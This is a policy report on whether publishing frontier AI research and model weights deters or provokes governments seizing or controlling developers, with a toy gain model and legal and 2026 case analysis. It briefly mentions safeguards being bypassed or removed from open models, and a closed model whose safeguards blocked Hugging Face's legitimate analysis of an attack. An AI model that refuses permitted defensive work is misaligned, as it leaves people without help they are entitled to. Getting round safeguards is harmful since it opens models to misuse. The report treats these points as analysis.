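# Does publishing frontier research and model weights keep a government from taking control of the developer?

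## What openness is, what appropriation is, and why governments do it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. Some sell access and keep the model on their own servers, while others put it on the internet for anyone to copy. Governments watch both groups closely because a model that repairs a bank's software can also search another country's networks for weak points. Most governments have some legal means of taking control of private technology when they think security requires it.

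A developer that wants to stay independent might therefore consider publishing all of its research, code and models. A government might then have no reason to seize the company or force it to work for the state, since nobody needs to seize what is free to download. But news that a dangerous technology will soon be free to download might instead prompt officials to act. Or publishing may hardly matter, because officials mostly want things that can't be published, such as the company's engineers and computers.

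The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3*, 2026). The model's page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, promised "Open weights, released right here on this page" and counted down to July 27 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot AI released the weights that day, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

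For eleven days, everyone knew the model was coming, but only Moonshot had it. A government with power over Moonshot could still have stopped the release, but after July 27 no government could. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, cited a July 20 report that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. The US government could restrict only the users because it had no authority over Moonshot. The Chinese government had that authority and allowed the release.

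### Degrees of openness

A model like Kimi K3 consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the program and adjusts the weights to improve the output. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, a download of 1.56 terabytes according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026).

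The shallowest kind of openness is publishing a paper that describes how the developer built the model and how well it performs. Rivals learn what works, but they must still train their own model, and they may lack the tacit knowledge to do so, meaning the skills a technology requires that its published description doesn't convey.

Releasing code as well makes a model more open. Inference code runs a finished model and training code makes one, and companies often release only the inference code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example. They come with inference code but no training code, and their licence is restrictive, so specialists typically do not count them as open source.

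Open weights are a model's trained numerical parameters, published so that anyone can download and run the model. Publishing them is the step that matters most to a government. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examines how the US government might handle an AI crisis, stresses that the weights are the product of all the computing, data and research that went into training. Someone who has them can sometimes use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that users can adapt a model to new purposes with the weights alone, but cannot reproduce it from scratch without the training code and data.

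Publishing the training data as well closes most of that gap. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the term "fully open source" for systems whose developers release data, code, weights and documentation. The Open Source Initiative, a body that defines open-source software, accepts detailed information about the data in place of the data itself in its AI definition, a choice that remains contested. The Swiss project *Apertus 1.5* (2026) meets the stricter standard. Its developers released weights and training code under a permissive licence and identified every dataset they used, all of them public.

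A lab at the most open end of the scale publishes live, releasing its work as it produces it, including half-trained versions of the model and failed experiments. Radical openness, the policy this report examines, comes close to this. It is a standing policy of publishing research, code and model weights, including the most advanced, as soon as they exist.

Many open releases fall well short of radical openness. On August 10, 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would open the weights of its latest model, Muse Spark 1.2 (Sunil 2026, *Meta to release new AI model's weights*). The weights came out on October 15 as Muse Spark Open (Chen 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). By then Meta had a better model, Muse Wonder, which Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark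 Open*, described as one the company wants to keep proprietary. A government that wanted Muse Wonder would not find it online. Moonshot came closer to radical openness, since it called Kimi K3 its most capable model. It released the weights with a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure software (Yicai 2026, *月之暗面发布Kimi K3模型权重、技术报告*).

### Forms of appropriation

State appropriation is any act by which a government takes ownership, use or control of a private developer's technology without the developer's free consent. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the extreme end of a continuum and treats the practical questions as who holds the model, who may use it and who decides on its release.

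The mildest form is prepublication review, in which a developer shows its research to a government agency before publishing it, by agreement or by order. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary version, in which labs give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. That same month, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The government's review of frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models from US companies (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

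A government review is not appropriation if the company freely agrees to it. But it is hard to tell whether a company agreed freely when the agency asking also influences its access to chips, electricity, permits and public contracts. According to the Cairo Review article, several AI executives now believe that the government expects early access whatever the terms of the order.

Under a secrecy order, the US government forbids an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application, but the inventor still owns it. A ban on releasing a model's weights would work in much the same way.

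A compulsory licence is permission from the state to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for payment. The owner keeps the patent and can go on selling the invention, but loses the right to refuse that use.

Under compelled supply, or commandeering, the state forces a developer to supply it or work for it while the company stays in private hands. This takes away more of the developer's power to refuse than a licence does, because a licence only lets the government use what the inventor has already described. The American law cited most often is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters, which is far less than making them work for the state. But the Cairo Review article lists priority orders in the style of that law among the tools officials might turn to if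 a leading lab refused to allow certain uses.

A government can also become a part owner. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 the president showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI labs. A shareholder gets some say over the whole company, including its future models. Buying shares is an investment unless the company sells them under threat, which makes it appropriation.

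Under full nationalisation, the state owns the developer. Wasil and colleagues imagine a government nationalising a company whose AI system speeds up its own development beyond the company's control. The government halts the work, secures the weights and continues in a national project. A state could get nearly the same result without buying anything. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). Such a project might absorb so much of the available computing capacity that nobody outside it could train a frontier model.

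The state faces greater difficulties as it moves up this scale. Taking over a large American lab would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that no court would settle quickly. Researchers can also quit, which the Cairo Review article gives as a reason for Beijing to prefer steering its labs to owning them, even though it has far more coercive power than Washington.

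### Use, denial and the remainder

Governments have two basic motives for appropriating a technology, to use it themselves and to keep it from rivals, and they choose their tools accordingly. A secrecy order, for example, does not give the state a working model, so it serves only the second motive. A compulsory licence serves only the first, because rivals can still read the patent.

The use motive is the state's wish to have the technology for its own purposes, on its own terms. A government can usually buy access to a commercial model, but the seller may attach conditions, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If the weights are published, a government can download the model and run it on a private network without asking anyone. A licence may still forbid some uses, but developers have little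 means of enforcing it.

States driven by this motive may not care about owning the science. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI with nuclear technology and argues that the government ends up claiming control over strategic applications, while the underlying physics or mathematics stays free. If that is right, a lab that publishes its research gives away something the state would not have claimed anyway.

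The denial motive is the state's wish to keep the technology from rivals, criminals or the public. Wasil and colleagues describe a case where this motive would be strong. A company plans to release the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It has trained the model to refuse such requests, and its executives think the safeguards will hold. A few months after the release, somebody finds a cheap way around them. The government cannot recall the weights, so to be useful it has to act beforehand, either by banning the release of such models or by requiring the company to show that the risk is acceptably low. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also starts from the fact that publication ends the developer's control, so regulators have to find some other point at which to act.

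Wanting to deny rivals powerful AI is not always a reason to oppose openness. Amodei's greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether they publish the weights.

A government can hold both motives at once. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and many observers took this as a promise that Chinese labs could keep publishing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that the next item in the speech was a call for "security and controllability". In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. The draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, but it would tighten supervision of transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad.

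Whatever its motive, a state that acts against a lab may also gain the staff, know-how, computing capacity, and next model that the developer still holds after publishing. This remainder is large for a frontier lab, because few organisations have the hardware to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and even fewer have people who could train its successor.

### A simple model

Suppose a government is deciding whether to act against a lab or leave it alone. Its net gain from acting is

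gain = U(1 − a) + D(p − q) + R − C

U is the value to the state of using the technology, and *a* is the share of that value it can get without acting, so the first term is the value of the extra use it gains by acting. D is the value of keeping the technology from rivals. The chance that rivals get it is *p* if the state does nothing and *q* if it acts, so the second term is the value of the denial that acting achieves. R is the value of the remainder, and C is the cost of acting, including compensation, lawsuits and lost researchers. The state has a reason to act when the total is above zero.

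The numbers below are invented to show how the terms work against each other. Suppose R is 20, C is 60, and the lab is in one of three positions.

A closed lab publishes nothing. The state can get only a little of what it wants by buying access (*a* = 0.1). Rivals have some chance of stealing or matching the technology (*p* = 0.3), and tighter security under state control would reduce that chance (*q* = 0.1).

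When publication has been announced but isn't complete, *a* rises to 0.9, because the state only has to wait and download the model. It stays below 1 because running and adapting a huge model takes hardware and skill. Rivals can wait too, so *p* is 1. But the state can still stop the release, so *q* remains 0.1.

Once the weights are public, *a* is still 0.9, but *p* and *q* are both 1, and the state cannot take the model away from anyone.

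| Position of the lab | *a* | *p* | *q* | State that mainly wants use (U = 80, D = 10) | State that mainly wants denial (U = 20, D = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 34 | −6 |
| Publication announced | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | −23 | 34 |
| Already published | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −32 | −38 |

For a use-minded state, taking control of a closed lab brings 72 in use, 2 in denial and 20 in remainder. Subtracting 60 for the drawbacks of acting leaves 34. If the lab announces that it will publish, the use term drops to 8 and the state no longer has a reason to act. For a denial-minded state, the same announcement raises the denial term from 16 to 72, which creates a strong reason to act where there was none before.

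The same policy therefore deters one state and provokes the other. With these values of *a*, *p* and *q*, announcing publication changes the gain by −0.8U + 0.7D, which is positive when D exceeds U by more than about a seventh. So a lab needs to know what its government wants before it can tell whether a promise to publish protects it. Completed publication lowers the gain from acting for both states, to below the level for a closed lab.

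Moonshot spent eleven days in the dangerous middle row and Meta about two months. A lab with a policy of radical openness never leaves that row, because it has always, in effect, announced the publication of its next model. It therefore can't reduce the danger by getting through the row quickly. Officials can read the policy and act while the model is still in training.

China's draft controls show how a government can act on a developer's next model. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said two AI developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. People all over the world were already using DeepSeek's earlier models, so registration could govern only later ones. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *No,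 China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the flow of open models, though it was not doing so.

The middle row is sensitive to *q*. If *q* is 0.6 instead of 0.1, the denial-minded state's gain falls from 34 to −6, so it leaves the lab alone. Stopping one lab denies a rival little if another lab will soon publish something as good. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

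The cost of acting depends on the form the state chooses, which works against the lab. A ban on release alone gives the state no use and no remainder, but it costs less than a takeover. If it costs 10 instead of 60, the denial-minded state gains 62 from it, almost twice what it would gain from a takeover. A lab could therefore be quite safe from nationalisation and still be forbidden to publish.

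Finally, raising R from 20 to 70 makes every cell in the table positive: 84, 27 and 18 for the state that wants use, and 44, 84 and 12 for the state that wants denial. Publishing still changes how much the state gains by acting, but no longer whether it gains. In this example, that happens once R passes 58, just below the cost of acting. Above that point, a government will want the lab for its people, its computers and its next model, whatever the lab has published.

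## The view that publishing removes the motive

The argument that publishing protects a developer has five steps.

1. A government takes control of a company's technology when it wants something that it can't get more cheaply in another way.
2. Anyone can download published weights and run them, and that includes every ministry, army and intelligence agency.
3. So a government that seizes the developer of a published model gains no model that it lacked before.
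4. The seizure still costs it compensation, years of lawsuits and the researchers who resign.
5. A government that compares the gain with the cost will therefore leave the developer alone.

This argument is a reconstruction: several writers have made parts of it, but hardly anyone has put it in exactly this form. It also leaves aside the denial motive and the remainder. In the simple model above, complete publication removes the denial term, leaving a gain of U(1 − a) + R − C. The argument works if the first term is tiny and the remainder R is less than the cost C.

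The idea that governments act because they lack access fits one recent case well. According to the German broadcaster DW, the US defence secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because he wanted unrestricted access to Claude. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects that the government would have demanded Claude without the limits in Anthropic's contract. The government could then say that it was asking for an existing product, with the same weights, on different terms. A model published under a permissive licence has no such limits for an official to make the developer remove.

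### Using a model without its vendor

Jared James Grogan takes the step about access furthest in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint dated March 9, 2026. He describes several problems for a government that rents a closed model. The seller can change its usage policy or stop the service, and it may run out of money, since the leading labs depend on new rounds of investment. Many of its staff could not get security clearances. The seller also keeps the weights, so the government can't inspect them to find out how the model will behave. Grogan thinks the seller's freedom to change its mind is a bigger problem for the state than any particular restriction, and points out that the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI almost identical to those it had just refused from Anthropic.

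Holding the weights removes these dependencies. Officials can train the model further on classified data on a private network and run it there for as long as they like. The model will still work if the developer goes bankrupt or comes to regret the release. Grogan calls open weights "the most governable architecture" from the standpoint of the government using them, though people usually think of them as the hardest kind of AI to control.

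OpenAI's gpt-oss is the main example for this view. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Before the release, OpenAI made versions that would not refuse dangerous requests, as an attacker might, and decided that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risk. A defence agency can also remove any refusals that get in its way. It can download the files from Hugging Face and retrain the model on secret documents without a contract with OpenAI.

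Grogan also discusses draft US procurement rules from March 2026 that would make AI vendors grant the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use. He reads them as an attempt to get by contract what open weights would have provided anyway. This is good evidence that publishing removes the motive for a takeover, since officials wanted something an open developer has already given up.

His comparison with key escrow is weaker. In the 1990s the US government wanted to hold spare keys to commercial encryption so that officials could read messages when needed. Grogan describes open weights as another form of the same demand. But escrow would have given officials access that nobody else had, whereas published weights give everyone the same access. A government that wants exclusive access will not accept published weights as a substitute.

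Grogan's single-author preprint makes very strong claims about the industry. It says that training huge models gives a company no lasting advantage and that open models have already caught up with closed ones. Grogan cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of less than $6 million, but such figures usually leave out the research and failed experiments before the final training run. Four months later, *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) still put the gap between open and closed models at several quarters, though it noted that even sceptics rated Kimi K3 about level with the best public models from early that year. Grogan also acknowledges that he inferred much of his account of secret government AI because the work is classified. None of this affects his point about running a model without its vendor, which requires only the model file and enough hardware.

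Grogan is advising governments, and he wants Washington to ensure that good American open models exist. He says much less about whether publishing protects the company. He expects the state to end up controlling strategic uses of AI in any case, so on his account open weights only let the state avoid a fight with the developer.

There are other ways to avoid that fight. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) addresses the same problem, that a supplier's policies or updates can limit what a military can decide. It proposes systems in which one model can replace another while suppliers keep their trade secrets. If three closed labs sell similar models, a government that falls out with one can buy from the others. Good competitors therefore give a closed lab some of the protection that publishing is said to provide.

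### What publication changes in law

Publishing also changes what a government can legally take. American law can protect secret weights as a trade secret, meaning information that its owner works to keep confidential and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

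Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get its pesticides approved. The agency used such data to judge other companies' applications and could disclose it. The Court held that using or disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. It found no taking for data submitted after 1978, because the law then set out what the agency could do with the data and Monsanto chose to submit it anyway.

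The Court also said that owners who reveal a secret to people with no duty to keep it lose their property right. So while a lab keeps its weights secret, a government that takes them may owe the lab their value. Once the lab publishes them, it loses that right, and officials can copy the file for free, like anyone else. Anything the lab holds back, such as its training data or unpublished methods, can still be a trade secret.

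Once the weights are public, a government doesn't have to take them, but it would also owe less compensation for taking over the lab, and the prospect of a huge bill was one of the things that made a takeover unattractive. A government that wants the company for its engineers will pay less for it if its most valuable secret is already public. In the model, C falls along with the gain. Secrecy doesn't guarantee compensation, however. Monsanto lost the claim over its later data because it had accepted the government's conditions, and a lab that needs a federal licence or contract might face similar ones.

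Publishing weights also removes them from US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs under the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country.

On June 12, 2026, the department used them against a closed lab, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department later reversed the Fable ban.

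Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful, because users of a hosted model never see the technology itself. But access to the weights probably does count as an export, so a closed lab's own foreign engineers could need licences. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) says that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad and that the order shut most of the engineers out. That overstates the order's effect, since it did not cover citizens or lawful residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other.

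A licensing letter of this kind would not apply to a model that anyone can download. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software falls outside the export rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that if neither an item nor an activity falls under the rules, the person responsible has no obligations under them.

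The US government once made this distinction specifically for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, created an export category for the weights of advanced closed models. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained at the time. The second exemption follows the argument in this section almost exactly, and applies it to denying others a model as well as using it, since there is no point in guarding a model if a better one is already free to download.

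The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. As a result, the export list no longer has an entry for model weights of any kind. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the new rule's main changes, and none affects the exclusion for published technology. Closed weights can still fall under the general rules, as Anthropic found in June, but published weights do not.

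This protection is real but limited. Officials wrote the exclusion and can change it, and they have already made exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make a gun. The exclusion doesn't cover classified technology, and it may not cover weights whose licence restricts who can pass them on. It also covers only technology that is already public, so it doesn't help a developer whose release is a week away.

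Other laws might stop a ban. Stout notes that the emergency-powers statute behind most US sanctions exempts informational materials, and that courts relied on this exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Constitutional protection for speech might also apply, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

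### Who else makes the argument

Most defenders of open AI have reasons for it other than preventing a government takeover. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that today's AI, closed models included, grew out of shared research. From the New World's *The Case For Open Source* says that open development avoids paying twice for the same training and makes the US military stronger. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, written in the week after the order against Anthropic, Kevin Xu and a co-author defend open source as good for education, competition and innovation. They mention that the government might take shares in the leading labs but do not suggest that publishing would prevent it. They worry that the government will ban open source next.

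The closest statement comes from a reader's comment under Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, a newsletter post by supporters of gun rights. The post says that people should hold dangerous technology widely, as Americans hold guns, and that AI companies should have sued the government instead of cooperating. The commenter thinks the companies couldn't afford to sue, because they lose a great deal of money and need enormous amounts of capital and equipment, so they are easy to pressure. The commenter thinks open models that people run on their own machines are different, and that the activists who fought government limits on encryption in the 1990s won mainly because nobody could stop the software from spreading.

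The comment may well be right about the software, but a government can still reach the developer's offices, bank accounts and employees, even if nobody can recall the files it released. The commenter seems aware of this, since they advise adopting a business model that needs less money, which the big labs don't have.

Others say that openness protects customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that companies could run it on their own hardware in any country. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open weights so that they could "control their fate". These buyers were protecting themselves from Washington and from American vendors. Their fears bring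 the developer some business but do not protect it from its own government.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, has argued nearly the opposite of this view. According to Stout, Ball thinks that free models discourage investment in new ones. He expects that if open weights came to dominate, the result would be "full AI communism", in which the government provides AI as a public service. If he is right, a developer that publishes everything avoids seizure but ends up dependent on government funding.

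Stout replies that private companies supply a lot of free software. They fund the development of Linux, for example, because they make money from products that run on it. This is a fair answer for companies that sell chips or cloud services, but it is less convincing for a lab that sells only models. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the lab has to find that money before it has a model to give away.

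### Exclusive use and the model held back

A government may want a model because other governments don't have it. Publishing the model gives the government access to it but removes that advantage. For example, a program that finds weak points in foreign networks is much less useful to an army if the owners of those networks can run it too and fix the weak points first.

Defenders of the argument can answer that seizing the company after publication would not bring the advantage back. This is correct, so exclusive use is a motive for seizure only while the weights are still secret. They can also answer that exclusive use was never possible. Graylin and Rosenwasser believe that American attempts to keep AI from China pushed Chinese labs to build cheap open alternatives. On OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under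 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But those numbers partly reflect price, and a cheap model can get most of the traffic without being the best at breaking into networks.

A government can build its own advantage on top of a public model. Grogan expects agencies to train open models further on intelligence reports and operational records that no other country has. They would then have a version nobody else could copy, without taking control of the developer. This should work well for analysing intelligence, where the secret data matters most, but less well for finding software flaws, where the model's underlying ability matters more. Open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by a few months, which is long enough to use a flaw before anyone repairs it. So publishing does not satisfy a government that wants a lead in finding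 software flaws.

The other objection is that the published model may not be the developer's best. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but not those of GPT-5, which it released the same month. Meta published Muse Spark but not Muse Wonder. In such cases the government can download the lesser model but has as much reason as before to try to get the better one.

The Pentagon's behaviour supports this objection. In February 2026, half a year after gpt-oss came out, it signed an agreement with OpenAI that left the company's safety systems in place and ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have had little reason to accept a vendor's conditions if gpt-oss had already solved the problem of depending on a vendor, as Grogan believes. More likely, it wanted better models than the ones it could download.

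Radical openness answers this objection directly, because a lab that always publishes its most advanced model has no better one in reserve. The exemption in the 2025 export rule and the more recent decision to leave American open-weight models out of the federal review of frontier models both suggest that officials can accept this reasoning. But Hess reports that the White House has no plans to publish the framework for that review, so its reasons for the decision are hard to judge. It may have decided that published models can't be controlled, or it may think that American open models are not yet capable enough to worry about. In the second case, the exemption from review would last only until an American lab published a model that was capable enough.

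## The view that publishing provokes control

Nobody can recall a published model, so officials who think the next one will be dangerous have to stop it before release. People who believe that publishing provokes control argue that a lab's promise to publish its best work therefore gives its government a deadline to act.

People who hold this view assume that when a technology is dangerous, a government cares more about keeping it from others than about using it. A closed lab is then a tolerable risk, because thieves may never get in and the state can help the lab improve its security. Better security doesn't help if the lab plans to publish its weights. The government has to persuade the lab not to publish, forbid the release or take over the lab before the release date the lab has chosen.

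Mark and Scher, policy researchers at American AI safety organisations, make a recent version of the argument that publishing provokes control in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They want developers to release frontier models only once the government can assure the public that the models are safe, partly because governments will not want to "hand key intellectual property to rivals". They also discuss letting agencies classify AI research, as the United States does with nuclear research. The release rule would cover closed models too, so publishing is not the only thing that would lead the government to intervene. But both measures would affect a radically open lab, since it publishes its models and its research.

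### Bostrom on races and nationalisation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through much of the theory in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), years before any open model was capable enough to cause concern. He mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as promptly as possible, which is close to radical openness without the weights. His main subject is the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he discusses nationalisation in passing.

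He expects openness to tighten the race to build such a system. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay near the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a long lead can wait and stay ahead, but one in a close race would lose its lead to someone less careful. The same happens if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Even a government with no foreign enemies has a reason to close an open lab if it accepts this argument.

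Openness also makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom is less sure who would gain. If algorithms are free, computing power matters more, and it tends to go to those who are already wealthy, and governments can partly control it. But if the last step to superintelligence is a single clever idea, free publication helps whichever small group has that idea. An open lab would worry a government much more in the second case.

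Bostrom suggests that two kinds of openness might affect nationalisation in opposite ways. Openness about capabilities, meaning what AI can do now and when the next advances will come, might make nationalisation more likely because a government could see when and where to step in. Openness about science and code might make it less likely because development would spread across more places and countries, a lab would hold less proprietary material worth taking, and researchers might come to dislike government control. Supporters of this view and of its opposite can therefore both cite him.

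A lab can describe an algorithm without revealing how good its best system is, but anyone who downloads a model can measure what it does. Publishing weights therefore shows the government what the lab can do, while also leaving less for the government to take.

Bostrom also points out that a policy of openness is no real commitment to share the benefits of AI if the developer can drop it later. This is a problem for a lab that hopes publishing will protect it, because a firmer commitment to publish does more to deter a state that wants to use the technology from taking control, but also does more to provoke a state that wants to keep the technology from others.

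### Two forecasts from 2024

By 2024 people were proposing specific powers. The power over releases in Wasil and colleagues' bioweapon scenario would have covered only the few models that pose a credible threat to national security, such as those trained with a great deal of computing power. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) went further, with a plan modelled on how American regulators approve aircraft designs. A regulator would authorise large models before training, monitor the training and approve deployment afterwards. This would work better on a radically open lab than a check at release, which comes too late if the lab publishes half-trained versions during training.

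The best-known forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence. He expected the labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, rather than the government buying them. The government's relationship with the venture might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing. He also expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

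Security was one of his main reasons. He believed that private labs could not protect their weights from Chinese spies, that this alone made a government project necessary, and that the discovery of Chinese infiltration might well trigger it. He was writing about labs that fail to keep secrets, but an official who found that intolerable would probably be at least as alarmed by a lab that deliberately released its weights.

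Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputed the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's dates. Others accepted the dates but not his conclusion. One reader who defended Aschenbrenner in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* thought the government would want to control the algorithms as well as the weights, and therefore the researchers who know the algorithms.

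Some of what Aschenbrenner described has happened. He expected frightening demonstrations, possibly of AI hacking critical systems, to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). The order restricting Anthropic's models followed seven months later. But the leading labs have not merged and still compete as private companies. His forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true.

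American policy has become close to the reverse of what Wasil and colleagues proposed. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting rules for AI developers in January 2025. When his own administration began vetting models in 2026, it started with closed ones. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it was holding back a model at officials' request, and hours later Anthropic announced that officials had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. It reportedly exempts American open-weight models, the kind Wasil and colleagues thought most needed a licence. The American government has so far interfered more with labs that keep their weights private than with those that publish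 them.

### Whether denial comes first

On this view, officials will worry more about open models as models become more dangerous, and models have become more dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack on a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt.

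Officials have nevertheless kept weighing denial against other aims. The Biden administration exempted published weights from its 2025 export rule. *The Open Weight Paradox*, another LessWrong post, quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks", which leaves room for a later change of position. The Trump administration favours open models as long as American companies make them, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

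Restricting a model to keep it from attackers can also keep defenders from using it. Just Security reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. A government that cares about security could reasonably want open-weight models to be available.

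China offers a longer test. Webster notes that since DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, observers have speculated that Beijing would force its labs to stop releasing models openly, but the labs have continued to do so. Beijing has the means to stop them, since developers must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass its content checks before offering it to the public in China. So far, it has not made denying others access to the models its top priority.

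The claim that publication is final also needs some qualification. Nobody can withdraw the files, but a rival still needs hardware to run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a preprint with almost the same title as the LessWrong post, compares weights to encryption rather than to uranium centrifuges, because weights are files that anyone can copy instantly. It concludes that governments should control the chips instead, and warns that closing access to weights by itself pushes the problem to places where governments can see less.

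Chip controls would make the deadline less pressing. In the simple model from the first section, the state that mainly wants to deny rivals the technology gains 34 by taking over a lab that has announced publication, assuming rivals would certainly get the technology if the state did nothing. If chip controls cut that probability to 0.6, the gain falls to 2. But such controls would work best against poor or small rivals, and a government with this aim probably worries most about China, which makes some of its own chips and already trains frontier models.

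### Whether the state would notice in time

Wasil and colleagues identify three ways a government might fail to respond to a dangerous model: nobody tells it about the model, the official who hears doesn't know whom to tell, or senior people hear and have no plan. Under the Biden rules, a lab had to report the results of formal safety tests, but not something alarming that its staff noticed during development. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with lab employees, a whistleblower hotline and inspectors inside the companies.

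Much of this is less of a problem with an open lab, which makes its plans and work public. Officials can test what it has already released and estimate what it will release next. Even a foreign lab's plans can be enough for officials to assess a model before its weights are released. The British and American government testing bodies published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities four days before its weights came out.

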